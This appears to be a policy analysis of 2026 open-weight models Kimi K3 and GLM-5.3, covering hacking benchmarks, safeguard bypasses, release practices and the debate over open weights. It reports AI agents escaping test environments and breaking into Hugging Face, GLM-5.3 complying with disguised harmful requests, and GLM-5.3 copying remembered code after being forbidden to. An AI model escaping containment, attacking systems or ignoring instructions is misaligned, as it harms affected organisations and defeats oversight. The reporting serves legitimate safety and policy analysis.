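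The other test was the simulated 32-step attack on a company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven of ten. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent, so the average step is the better basis for comparison.

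An attacker may need only one success, however. If the true success rate is one in ten and attempts are independent, 22 attempts would give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. Repeated attempts would be harder on a real network, where failures attract attention. UK AISI and CAISI noted that their simulation had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that was built in deliberately. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

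Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. The institutes ran the American models without their server-side safeguards, as CAISI had done for GLM-5.2. With those safeguards on, a stronger American model might give an ordinary user less help with an attack than Kimi K3 would.

The institutes called the assessment preliminary. They ran only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone. UK AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. It planned to run its fuller set of tests on Kimi K3 once the weights were public.

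The Decoder suggested a reason why Kimi K3 did much better on general benchmarks than in hacking. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training the model on answers from Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so answers collected from its models would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation is a hypothesis, and it depends on the accusation being true. Moonshot may also have put little effort into training the model to hack, and GLM-5.3 soon showed how much such training can add.

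### How Moonshot released it

Moonshot AI gave a technical reason for publishing Kimi K3's weights after releasing the model. In its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the company wrote that it was working with hosting companies and open-source developers so that the model would run reliably. It listed one safety-related limitation, which is that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and it advised users who need firm boundaries to spell them out. The announcement contains no tests of hacking or dangerous biology.

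Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, has dozens of scores for reasoning, programming, office work and vision, but none for dangerous abilities or safeguards. A footnote counts refusals by other companies' models on Moonshot's private programming test, which includes some security tasks. Ten of the 80 tasks set off GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking safeguards, and GPT-5.5 refused three. These counts help readers judge whether refusals lowered the American models' scores. Moonshot gave no count for Kimi K3.

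Moonshot wrote its own licence for the weights, though any licence does little to stop an attacker. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on Moonshot's technical report, describes this licence as more restrictive than the MIT and Apache licences on six engineering tools that the company published with the model.

Kimi K3's size is a more practical obstacle. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost four times as many as GLM-5.2, and Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips. Few individuals have access to such hardware. But TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the release lets other companies run the model on their own infrastructure. A person who rents access from one of them needs only an ordinary computer, although the company can watch for misuse.

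### GLM-5.3's unexpected skill

Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2, which it had released two months earlier, so all the improvement came from further training. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, describes an "emergent" hacking capability that "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported that Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, although "emergent" could suggest that the skill appeared by itself.

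According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai needed more practice environments to train GLM-5.3 than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build them. Another agent checked whether each task was solvable and then graded the model's attempts. Z.ai wanted the model to be good at finding flaws, but the training also made it much better at exploiting them, according to the newsletter.

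Z.ai published these scores with the model:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws), percent | 84.5 | 77.2 | 80.0 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks), percent | 54.4 | 24.4 | 32.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (building attacks), tasks solved of 869 with the longer time limit | 130 | 39 | 70 | 247 | 293 |

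GLM-5.3 had the highest score on CyberGym, but its lead was less than one point in a single run of 1,507 tasks, which could easily be due to chance. It improved much more on the two tests of building attacks, more than doubling its predecessor's score on one and more than tripling it on the other, but still trailed both American models by a wide margin.

The comparison with Kimi K3 on ExploitGym is uncertain. The Italian technology company noze points out in its analysis, *GLM-5.3*, that Z.ai adjusted its time limits for how fast each model produces text instead of using clock time. noze takes this to mean that all the models could write the same amount. Z.ai's wording could also mean that the faster GLM-5.3 was able to write nearly three times as much as Kimi K3 before its time ran out. noze also notes that Z.ai did not run Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol on this test itself, so their scores may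 come from different conditions.

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without training a new base model. A year earlier, OpenAI's researchers had tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible and had gained little in hacking. Z.ai probably put in much more work, and its staff knew the model well, but another well-funded team could try something similar with GLM-5.2's public weights. CAISI's July results for GLM-5.2 therefore show what the model could do as released, but they are a poor estimate of what somebody could train it to do.

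### Two weeks with selected partners

On 14 August Z.ai opened GLM-5.3 to subscribers and API customers but withheld the weights for testing. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai restricted the most sensitive attack functions to vetted security partners under a trusted-access programme. Z.ai also said it had added safeguards to reject malicious requests while still allowing defensive testing. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese lab that had previously given safety publicly as its reason for delaying open weights.

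Axios reported that Z.ai acknowledged it could not control how people modified or used the model after release. The trusted-access programme could therefore keep those functions from the public only until the weights came out. Since then, it has been able to restrict only what Z.ai's own service provides.

The weights became public on 28 August according to Cornelißen (2026), who wrote *GLM-5.3* the next day, but noze gives the date as 25 August. The model card does not describe any changes Z.ai made to the model during the delay, what the partners found, or how often the new safeguards worked. Cornelißen concluded that outsiders could not judge what the two-week delay had achieved.

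Even if Z.ai changed nothing, the delay may have given defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers had the weights. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects. It also offered to scan other projects' code for their maintainers with a GLM model.

Two weeks is a short time for that work, though, because repairing a flaw means writing a correction, testing it and getting users to install it. Anthropic had given selected defenders a much longer head start with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar skills that it announced about five months before the end of September. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A developer that has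 decided to publish its weights can give defenders a similar head start only by waiting longer, and competitors may overtake it in the meantime.

### A licence aimed at large hosts

GLM-5.3's licence follows the permissive MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. A company must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if it gives customers real control over running or fine-tuning the model and its revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months. Z.ai decides what the review covers. According to noze, the condition does not apply to products that only use the model for particular features.

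The review could help if Z.ai used it to make the largest cloud companies screen requests. But smaller hosting companies and anyone who runs the model privately can skip it. The review may also have a commercial purpose, since the companies it covers could compete with Z.ai's own service.

A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, has a plain MIT licence without the review. By 2 September people had downloaded it 441,348 times, almost five times as often as the full model. Z.ai's published hacking scores are for the full model, so they don't measure how well the smaller version can hack.

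The full model is also hard to run. Its most compressed version takes up 217 gigabytes, and Cornelißen calculated that a computer costing about €10,000 could only just hold a better one. He argued that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggested, because anyone with that much money could already pay for a closed model. That argument is fair for requests that closed models will answer. But he also noted that no provider can cut off someone who runs the model privately. This matters most for requests that closed models block.

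### Tests of GLM-5.3 after its release

Several outside groups have tested GLM-5.3 since August. CAISI's assessment of 17 September found it the most capable open-weight model for hacking, as Fasano and colleagues reported in Anthropic's own analysis twelve days later. On 30 October, Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in which GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, consistent with the improvement Z.ai had reported, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

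Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 refused openly harmful requests but agreed to 64 percent of them when they came with a misleading explanation, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*. The model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance.

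Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that a free competitor is dangerous, but the security company Irregular reached a similar conclusion about the safeguards. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the version Z.ai officially released refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Any changes Z.ai made during the delay did not make the model refuse this kind of work. GLM-5.2 had also refused none of the long practical tasks, though it refused most questions with a stated malicious purpose.

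Open models have also improved quickly at long attacks in Irregular's tests. GLM-5.2 had completed none of Irregular's scenarios. In August, Kimi K3 became the first open model to complete one, and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 at least once. Closed models remain well ahead. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed all 12, although Realtid notes that the sets of scenarios were not identical.

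Another of Irregular's findings casts some doubt on GLM-5.3's skill at finding flaws. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that, in tests on open-source code, the model reconstructed code from memory in about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined. Those tests did not forbid this, but a model that remembers a program may not have to discover the flaw. When Irregular forbade the practice in a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly did it anyway.

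CyberGym, where GLM-5.3 had its best result, also uses known flaws. Z.ai removed the projects' version histories and restricted internet access to prevent cheating, but those measures cannot remove what a model memorised in training. The score of 84.5 percent may therefore overstate how well GLM-5.3 would find flaws in unfamiliar software. That limitation matters less for an attacker who wants to exploit a flaw that is already public.

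### Brockman's warning

Two days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on his blog that open-weight models with hacking skills only months behind the frontier were already available. He expected the next one, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* reports that he did not name the model but linked to GLM-5.3. OpenAI competes with open-weight developers. Brockman's post came weeks after more than 50 companies defended open weights in an open letter, which the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* describes.

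DeepLearning.AI's newsletter replied that early tests of other open models "suggest the alarm may exceed the threat". Its evidence was Kimi K3's failure to achieve full code execution on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, compared with an average of 20 for the best closed models. (The US models had their safeguards off.)

That was good evidence about Kimi K3, but Brockman was warning about a different model. The newsletter also reported Z.ai's figures, which put GLM-5.3 already halfway between Kimi K3 and the leading American models on ExploitBench. Later tests weakened the reply further. In Anthropic's test, GLM-5.3 did about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been unwilling to release to everyone.

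The newsletter was right that a wide gap remained, and Irregular's scenarios suggest that the newest closed models are still far ahead. But a company with poor defences may be vulnerable to a model well below the level of the best closed one. Brockman's forecast was about real attacks, and these benchmarks can't show whether GLM-5.3 has made them more common.

In the same post, Brockman admitted that OpenAI had underestimated its own models' hacking skills. In July its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The incident showed that closed models can also cause harm, even without a malicious user. It is also a reason to be cautious about reassuring test results, including Kimi K3's, because developers can misjudge what a model will do outside a test.

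Defenders of open weights can point to the investigation that followed the break-in. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because safeguards on leading American models had blocked its requests for help. An investigator has to examine the same malicious code as an attacker, so a strict filter may block both.

### What the two companies published on biology

The model card for GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's announcement and model card for Kimi K3 contain no results on dangerous biology. The nearest scores are for general science. Moonshot reported that Kimi K3 scored 93.5 percent on GPQA Diamond, the same as GPT-5.5 and about half a point below GPT-5.6 Sol. As with GLM-5.2, this score is poor evidence of how well the model could help in a laboratory.

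Z.ai helped produce Concordia AI's framework, which recommends lower thresholds for open weights than for closed models. But without a biology result, nobody can tell whether GLM-5.3 would cross such a threshold. Z.ai did report at least three scores for GLM-5.3's hacking skill, and acted on them before the release.

Commercial interest probably explains much of this difference. Customers want a model that can find flaws in their own software, so a high CyberGym score helps to sell it. Far fewer customers would choose a general model for its skill in virology. Z.ai was training and testing hacking skill, so it noticed when that skill grew faster than expected. If the same training had improved the model's ability to help with biology experiments, Z.ai might not have noticed without a separate test.

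Outside tests of GLM-5.2 are a rough guide to GLM-5.3, because the two share a base model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, and SaferAI found it only a few months behind in dual-use biology. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 percent on GPQA Diamond in CAISI's test, and GLM-5.3 scored 91.7 percent in the newsletter's figures. The gap was larger on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, where GLM-5.3 scored 62.5 percent with tools, up from 54.7. GLM-5.3 probably knows little more biology than GLM-5.2 but may be better at using search and software to answer difficult questions.

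Kimi K3 would be particularly useful to test because, unlike the two large GLM models, it accepts images. It could attempt the Virology Capabilities Test questions that depend on pictures, and a user could show it a photograph of a failed experiment.

One small audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), has begun to examine Kimi K3's dual-use knowledge and refusals. It tested the model on Moonshot's service with the company's filter on, and on another company's servers without a filter. The comparison is useful for biology, where closed models' safeguards rely heavily on classifiers. But the unfiltered version also ran with its reasoning turned off, so any difference between the two could come from the filter, the missing reasoning, or both.

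## The July 2026 open letter and the case for open weights

Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July 2026 set off a dispute in the US over whether American companies should keep using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July a group of technology companies published an open letter on Microsoft's website, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open weights. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July. He also opposed a ban, but wanted mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models and doubted that wide access would help defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology, which the letter does not mention.

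### How the letter came about

Amodei cited reports that some US officials were considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Semafor reported that the US was also threatening Chinese AI companies with sanctions and that Beijing was vowing to retaliate. Not everyone in the administration wanted restrictions. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

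Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X.

Reports of the number of signatories range from 25 to more than 270 because companies kept adding their names. Nvidia's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), from the day of publication, lists 25. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 the same day, including OpenAI, which was not among the first 25. CBS News reported more than 70, evidently from an early version of the list. Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 a day later. *Cutting-off Access to Chinese Open-Weight AI Models Sparks Alarm Among U.S. Firms* (Tang, 2026) describes a separate letter about Chinese models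 that the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 start-ups, sent to Washington.

Many signatories would profit from wider use of open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers, and start-ups can build products on models they did not have to train. But Google and OpenAI also signed, although their strongest models are closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) called Anthropic the most prominent holdout. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on Microsoft's list either, as expected for a letter about American leadership. The companies behind the leading open models therefore made no commitments in it.

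### The signatories' arguments

Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let an organisation use a cheap, specialised model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when a problem requires one. They add that customers can keep control of their data and avoid dependence on one supplier, and that competition spreads beyond model developers to cloud services, chips and applications, which lowers prices.

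Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told Semafor that the safety question depends on who owns and operates the server, not on who made the model. A company that runs Kimi K3 on its own machines does not have to send any data to Moonshot, so this argument addresses the worry that American data will end up in China. It does not address misuse, because attackers can run the model on their own servers too.

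The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", that a developer loses control of the weights on release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban, because they think defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and because outside researchers can examine open models, find their flaws and develop safeguards. They add that closed models can also be breached or misused, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

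Open weights have clearly helped outsiders find flaws. CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers, and Quan and colleagues could test many open models' ability to design toxins without asking the developers. But finding a flaw helps less with a model than with ordinary software, which the signatories use as their comparison. A business whose web server has a security hole is itself at risk, so it has a reason to install the fix. If an open-weight model helps too readily with weapons, the danger is to other people, and a user who wants that help will keep the old version.

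The signatories also warn that premature restrictions on open models could drive innovation overseas. This is one of their stronger arguments, because Chinese companies already publish the leading open models. If the US stopped its own companies from releasing comparable weights, an attacker could download Chinese ones instead. A ban on American businesses using Chinese models would not stop attackers either. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, told Fortune that such a ban would set an awful precedent.

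The letter is weakest on when to act. The signatories want rigorous evaluation, and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Governments can often learn from a limited hacking incident and tighten the rules afterwards. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. But the first demonstrated harm from a biological attack could be an epidemic, and by then nobody could withdraw the weights.

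### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-known example for the defence argument came a week before the letter. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an autonomous AI system broke into part of the company's infrastructure. A malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads. The intruder then collected passwords and other credentials and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend.

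Hugging Face wanted to use AI models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events left by the intruder. This required sending the models real attack code, which the safeguards on leading closed models blocked. Those models included Claude Opus and Claude Fable, according to CBS News. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Using AI, it reconstructed the timeline and identified the stolen credentials in hours instead of the usual days.

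When Hugging Face published this account, it did not know which model had attacked it, and suggested either a jailbroken closed model or an unrestricted open one. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models. This supports the signatories' point that closed models are not safe by default. But Ding and Anderson report that the open model Kimi K3 also broke out of a test environment, at UK AISI, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites.

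The case shows that a safeguard can block a defender during an emergency. It is weaker evidence that the defender needs open weights, because Hugging Face would also have had a usable model if Anthropic or another closed developer had approved its security team in advance. But only a model that Hugging Face could run itself provided the other advantage it described, that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials never left its own systems.

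Supporters of open weights drew broader conclusions from the episode than Hugging Face did. Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Nvidia argued that defenders who cannot run advanced AI on their own infrastructure are held back when speed matters most, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). It accepted that people can misuse open models, including for hacking, but denied that such risks were unique to open models. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised having a capable model vetted and ready before an incident.

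### Whether the defence argument carries over to biology

Biologists can run into the same kind of block, since their questions can resemble an attacker's. An open-weight model would answer more readily, and a laboratory could keep unpublished results on its own machines. Closed developers offer vetted institutions fuller answers, but the developers decide who qualifies.

A vaccine team usually has time to apply for such access, however, while Hugging Face had an intruder in its systems. The larger difference is that defenders can act on a model's answers sooner in a cyberattack. Once Hugging Face understood the attack, it closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. A model that helps design a vaccine speeds up one stage of a much longer process that includes testing, manufacturing and distribution.

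In his reply, Amodei said he worries that sufficiently capable models could help people quickly turn pandemic viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines.

Amodei's comparison concerns possible future models, and the evidence on existing ones is less alarming. The trial that gave novices Claude Opus 4 found no significant increase in how many completed the main laboratory tasks, though it was too small to rule out a substantial one. Amodei also compares the attacker's work with the slowest part of the defence, a vaccine. The DNA screening and outbreak detection in RAND's defence strategy could take effect much sooner. But neither depends on open weights, so they offer little support for the letter's claim about defenders.

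The argument from defence therefore applies only partly to biology. Open weights can help legitimate researchers whom closed models turn away, but the letter contains no evidence that this help would match what an attacker could gain from the same model.

### Amodei's position

Amodei published his reply as a statement of Anthropic's position. Some people had accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business, and he wrote that it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition but do little for security, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

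His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the US and use it for military dominance or repression. He considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the weights are public, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services. His second concern is misuse for hacking or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may be riskier than closed ones in this respect, wherever they come from, because developers can do little to safeguard or monitor them and cannot withdraw them.

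He proposed three measures:

- The US should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and act against smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers within months of the American frontier.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing for hacking, biological and alignment risks before release (alignment risks are those of a model acting against its developers' intentions).

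The first two would also slow Anthropic's competitors, including developers of open models. The third would apply to Anthropic as well, and would exempt less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities.

Amodei and the signatories agree on more than the public argument suggested. Both oppose a ban, value the access and competition that open weights bring, and want targeted legal measures against unlawful distillation. They disagree about who should produce evidence, and when. The signatories want to avoid restrictions until there is evidence of harm, while Amodei wants developers to test for danger before release, because a release cannot be undone. He left open whether the tests would show that open models are riskier, and mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make them safer.

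For biology, testing before release is the better rule, because waiting for a demonstrated harm could do so much damage. But Amodei expects too much of it when he writes that rigorous pre-release tests should settle whether attackers or defenders gain more. Researchers can test a model's knowledge and run trials to measure how much it helps people in the lab. Whether attackers or defenders gain more also depends on vaccine factories, DNA screening and hospitals, which no test of a model covers.

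Mandatory testing could also amount to a partial ban, depending on the pass mark. Anthropic acknowledged that an open-weight model might be unable to meet its ASL-3 requirements. If a government adopted similar requirements, developers could still publish weaker models but not those above the threshold. Amodei's opposition to banning open weights "as a category" is consistent with such a partial ban.

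A national rule would also miss most of the leading open models. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible, because preventing them is in China's interest too.

Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* argues for limits on open releases because a single major misuse could turn public opinion and end openness altogether. Supporters of open weights might find this case for caution easier to accept, since it appeals to their interest in keeping open releases going. The article calls for stronger safeguards, more resilient societies and clear thresholds for open release.

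### Differences among the developers

Meta, which had made its name in AI with the open-weight Llama models, signed the letter on the first day, although it had become more selective about its own releases. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Meta kept Muse Spark closed when it released the model in April 2026, but in August, a few weeks after the letter, it published the weights of another model, Muse Glimmer. OpenAI has a similar mixed policy, with open weights for gpt-oss and closed flagship models. Within a month of the letter, its president was warning about open models' hacking abilities.

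DeepSeek published a safety report with its R1 paper in *Nature* in September 2025. Its researchers acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce workable plans for making explosives, and that fine-tuning could remove a public model's protections. They rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and higher with DeepSeek's external risk controls, which anyone who downloads the weights can leave out. The researchers tested how R1 responds to harmful requests, which is poor evidence of how much it could help with dangerous biology.

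Shanghai AI Laboratory and OpenAI, not Alibaba, produced the main 2025 biology results for Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Alibaba has since become less open with its strongest models, and Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that it had released its newest flagship Qwen without weights. It may not have done so out of caution, since it had also kept the earlier Qwen3-Max closed.

### Xi Jinping's speech

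Chinese developers also depend on their government's permission. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported on 8 July that analysts thought regulation might soon change. Nine days later, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing" (Xi, 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, official translation). He then called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control.

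Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, read Xi Jinping's line on open source as a restatement of existing policy. In Sheehan (2026), *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, he notes that a 2023 Chinese initiative had included a very similar line. He would have expected a stronger endorsement if the government were fully committed to open releases. Xi ended with a saying about wise people adapting to change, which Sheehan thought might leave room for a different policy later.

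In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) likewise concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, so it evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. Open releases also serve its interests by spreading the use of Chinese technology around the world, undercutting expensive American models, and helping start-ups that lack the chips to serve every user themselves. Webster thinks hacking threats to Chinese interests might change this policy, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already monitors its domestic internet closely.

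### China's draft export controls

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the weights of a model that exceeds any one of three thresholds, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The table uses ChinaTalk's figures.

| Threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
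|---|---|
| At least 10^26 calculations in training | None released; the largest used about a fifth of that |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8 |
| World top ten for performance, usage, safety or another measure | Depends on the ranking, since the draft names no ranking body |

Weights that are already public would be exempt. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The government has also promised simpler procedures for open-source technology, possibly including automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. The draft may therefore slow open releases without stopping them.

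Companies had to begin registering exports immediately. On 22 October an account affiliated with Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The controls would not cover access through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The Chinese government would distinguish between handing over the weights and offering a service, as the closed American developers do.

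None of the three thresholds measures how dangerous a model is. A small model with unusual skill in virology could fall below the first two and not appear in any general ranking. A model could also need a licence because it ranked among the ten safest. The controls also have commercial aims, since they would protect valuable technology. The commerce ministry justified them by citing the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems. The Straits Times did not include biological weapons in its account of the risks, although the wider list of 40 technologies includes five from biomedicine.

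The public could comment on the draft rules until 15 November, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). Some developers changed their models before the rules were final. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking skills of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They describe no similar reduction in biology skills. But Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong that month that models' hacking ability, "and soon the bio ability", would reach the point where people could do harm with it.

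## What the small gap means for thresholds

In 2025 closed developers promised stronger safeguards for models above certain capability thresholds, and open-weight models have since come within months of the same general ability. People have argued for, or acted on, four conclusions about what should happen next:

- Closed safeguards lose their point once an equally capable open-weight model exists. David Sacks, the White House adviser, came close to this view after the Hugging Face break-in, when he saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble.
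- Closed safeguards still buy the months until an open model catches up. Anthropic acted on this view when it gave selected defenders a head start with Claude Mythos Preview.
- The same thresholds should bind open releases. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel called in Transformer for shared standards on open releases, and Dario Amodei wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models.
- The thresholds were too low, and developers should measure the risk again. Anthropic allowed for this in 2025, when it wrote that it might lift the ASL-3 safeguards from Claude Opus 4 after further testing.

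### An illustration with invented scores

Suppose a score from 0 to 100 measures how much a model could help someone with a dangerous biology task. O is the score of the best open-weight model after someone has removed its refusals, and A is the score of the best closed model that will still answer. If a closed model answers only some dangerous questions, A reflects only the help in those answers. An attacker will use whichever model helps most, so the help available to them is max(O, A), the higher of the two scores.

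All the scores in this table are invented.

| Situation | Best open model (O) | Best closed model | Closed help still available (A) | Attacker's ability without closed safeguards | Attacker's ability with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The open model is far behind | 50 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| The open model has caught up | 80 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| A jailbreak recovers some of the help | 50 | 80 | 65 | 80 | 65 |
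| A rival's closed model answers everything | 50 | 80 | 75 | 80 | 75 |
| The closed leader has moved ahead again | 80 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 80 |

Safeguards on closed models lower the attacker's ability by 30 points when the open model is far behind, and by nothing when it has caught up. Even perfect classifiers can't lower it by more than the closed models' lead over the open ones, so they can achieve little when that lead is small.

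A judgement about one release's marginal risk can be right and still be a poor guide for the industry when a rival model is also unguarded. Suppose two closed models both score 80, neither has safeguards, and the best open model scores 50. Either developer could correctly claim that nothing would change if it alone added safeguards, because attackers would switch to the other model. If both added them, the attacker's ability would fall to 50. Similarly, withholding only one of two equally capable open-weight models achieves nothing.

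### Matched models and newer ones

Closed models keep improving, so the comparison has to include time. Suppose the best closed model scores 80 in January, closed models gain two points a month, and open models trail by five months. By June an open model also scores 80, so safeguards on January's closed model no longer reduce what an attacker can do. But the newest closed model scores 90 by then, and its safeguards still prevent attackers from using the extra ten points of capability.

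Sacks's argument therefore holds only for older closed models that open-weight models have matched. By spring 2026, an open-weight model had very probably matched Claude Opus 4's general capabilities. If it had also matched Opus 4 in biology, the classifiers on Opus 4 no longer did much to limit a capable attacker, but those on Anthropic's newer models still could.

Attackers get each level of ability five months after closed models reach it, and this delay does not grow over time. The benefit depends on what defenders do in those months. In hacking, defenders can find and repair flaws. In biology, a few months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, but long enough for DNA suppliers to tighten their screening. Governments can also use the closed model's test results as an early warning of what anyone may soon be able to download, but they lose most of that benefit if they wait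 for the open release before acting.

Interconnects' *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* quotes Z.ai's founder as predicting that open-weight models would match Claude Fable 5 before the first quarter of 2027. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, so its safeguards would have delayed open access to similar capabilities by less than seven months. The founder had a product to promote, and Z.ai's next model was still far behind Fable 5 at hacking. But the article also expresses surprise that the lag had not grown as American companies added computing power.

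### What the scores leave out

The formula treats an answer from a closed model and an answer from a downloaded one as equally useful to an attacker, but the closed model's developer may notice the attacker. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and counter jailbreaks. A careful attacker can avoid this by switching to an open model of equal ability. Careless attackers may not bother, and the scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 were using Claude although people could already download capable open models. Monitoring therefore keeps some value after an open model catches up, even if blocking answers does not.

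Running the largest open models takes dozens of AI chips, and if a person rents access instead, the hosting company can monitor them. Jailbreaking a well-defended closed model takes time and expertise. These obstacles would stop some people but barely slow others, since anyone can download a smaller model with its refusals already removed.

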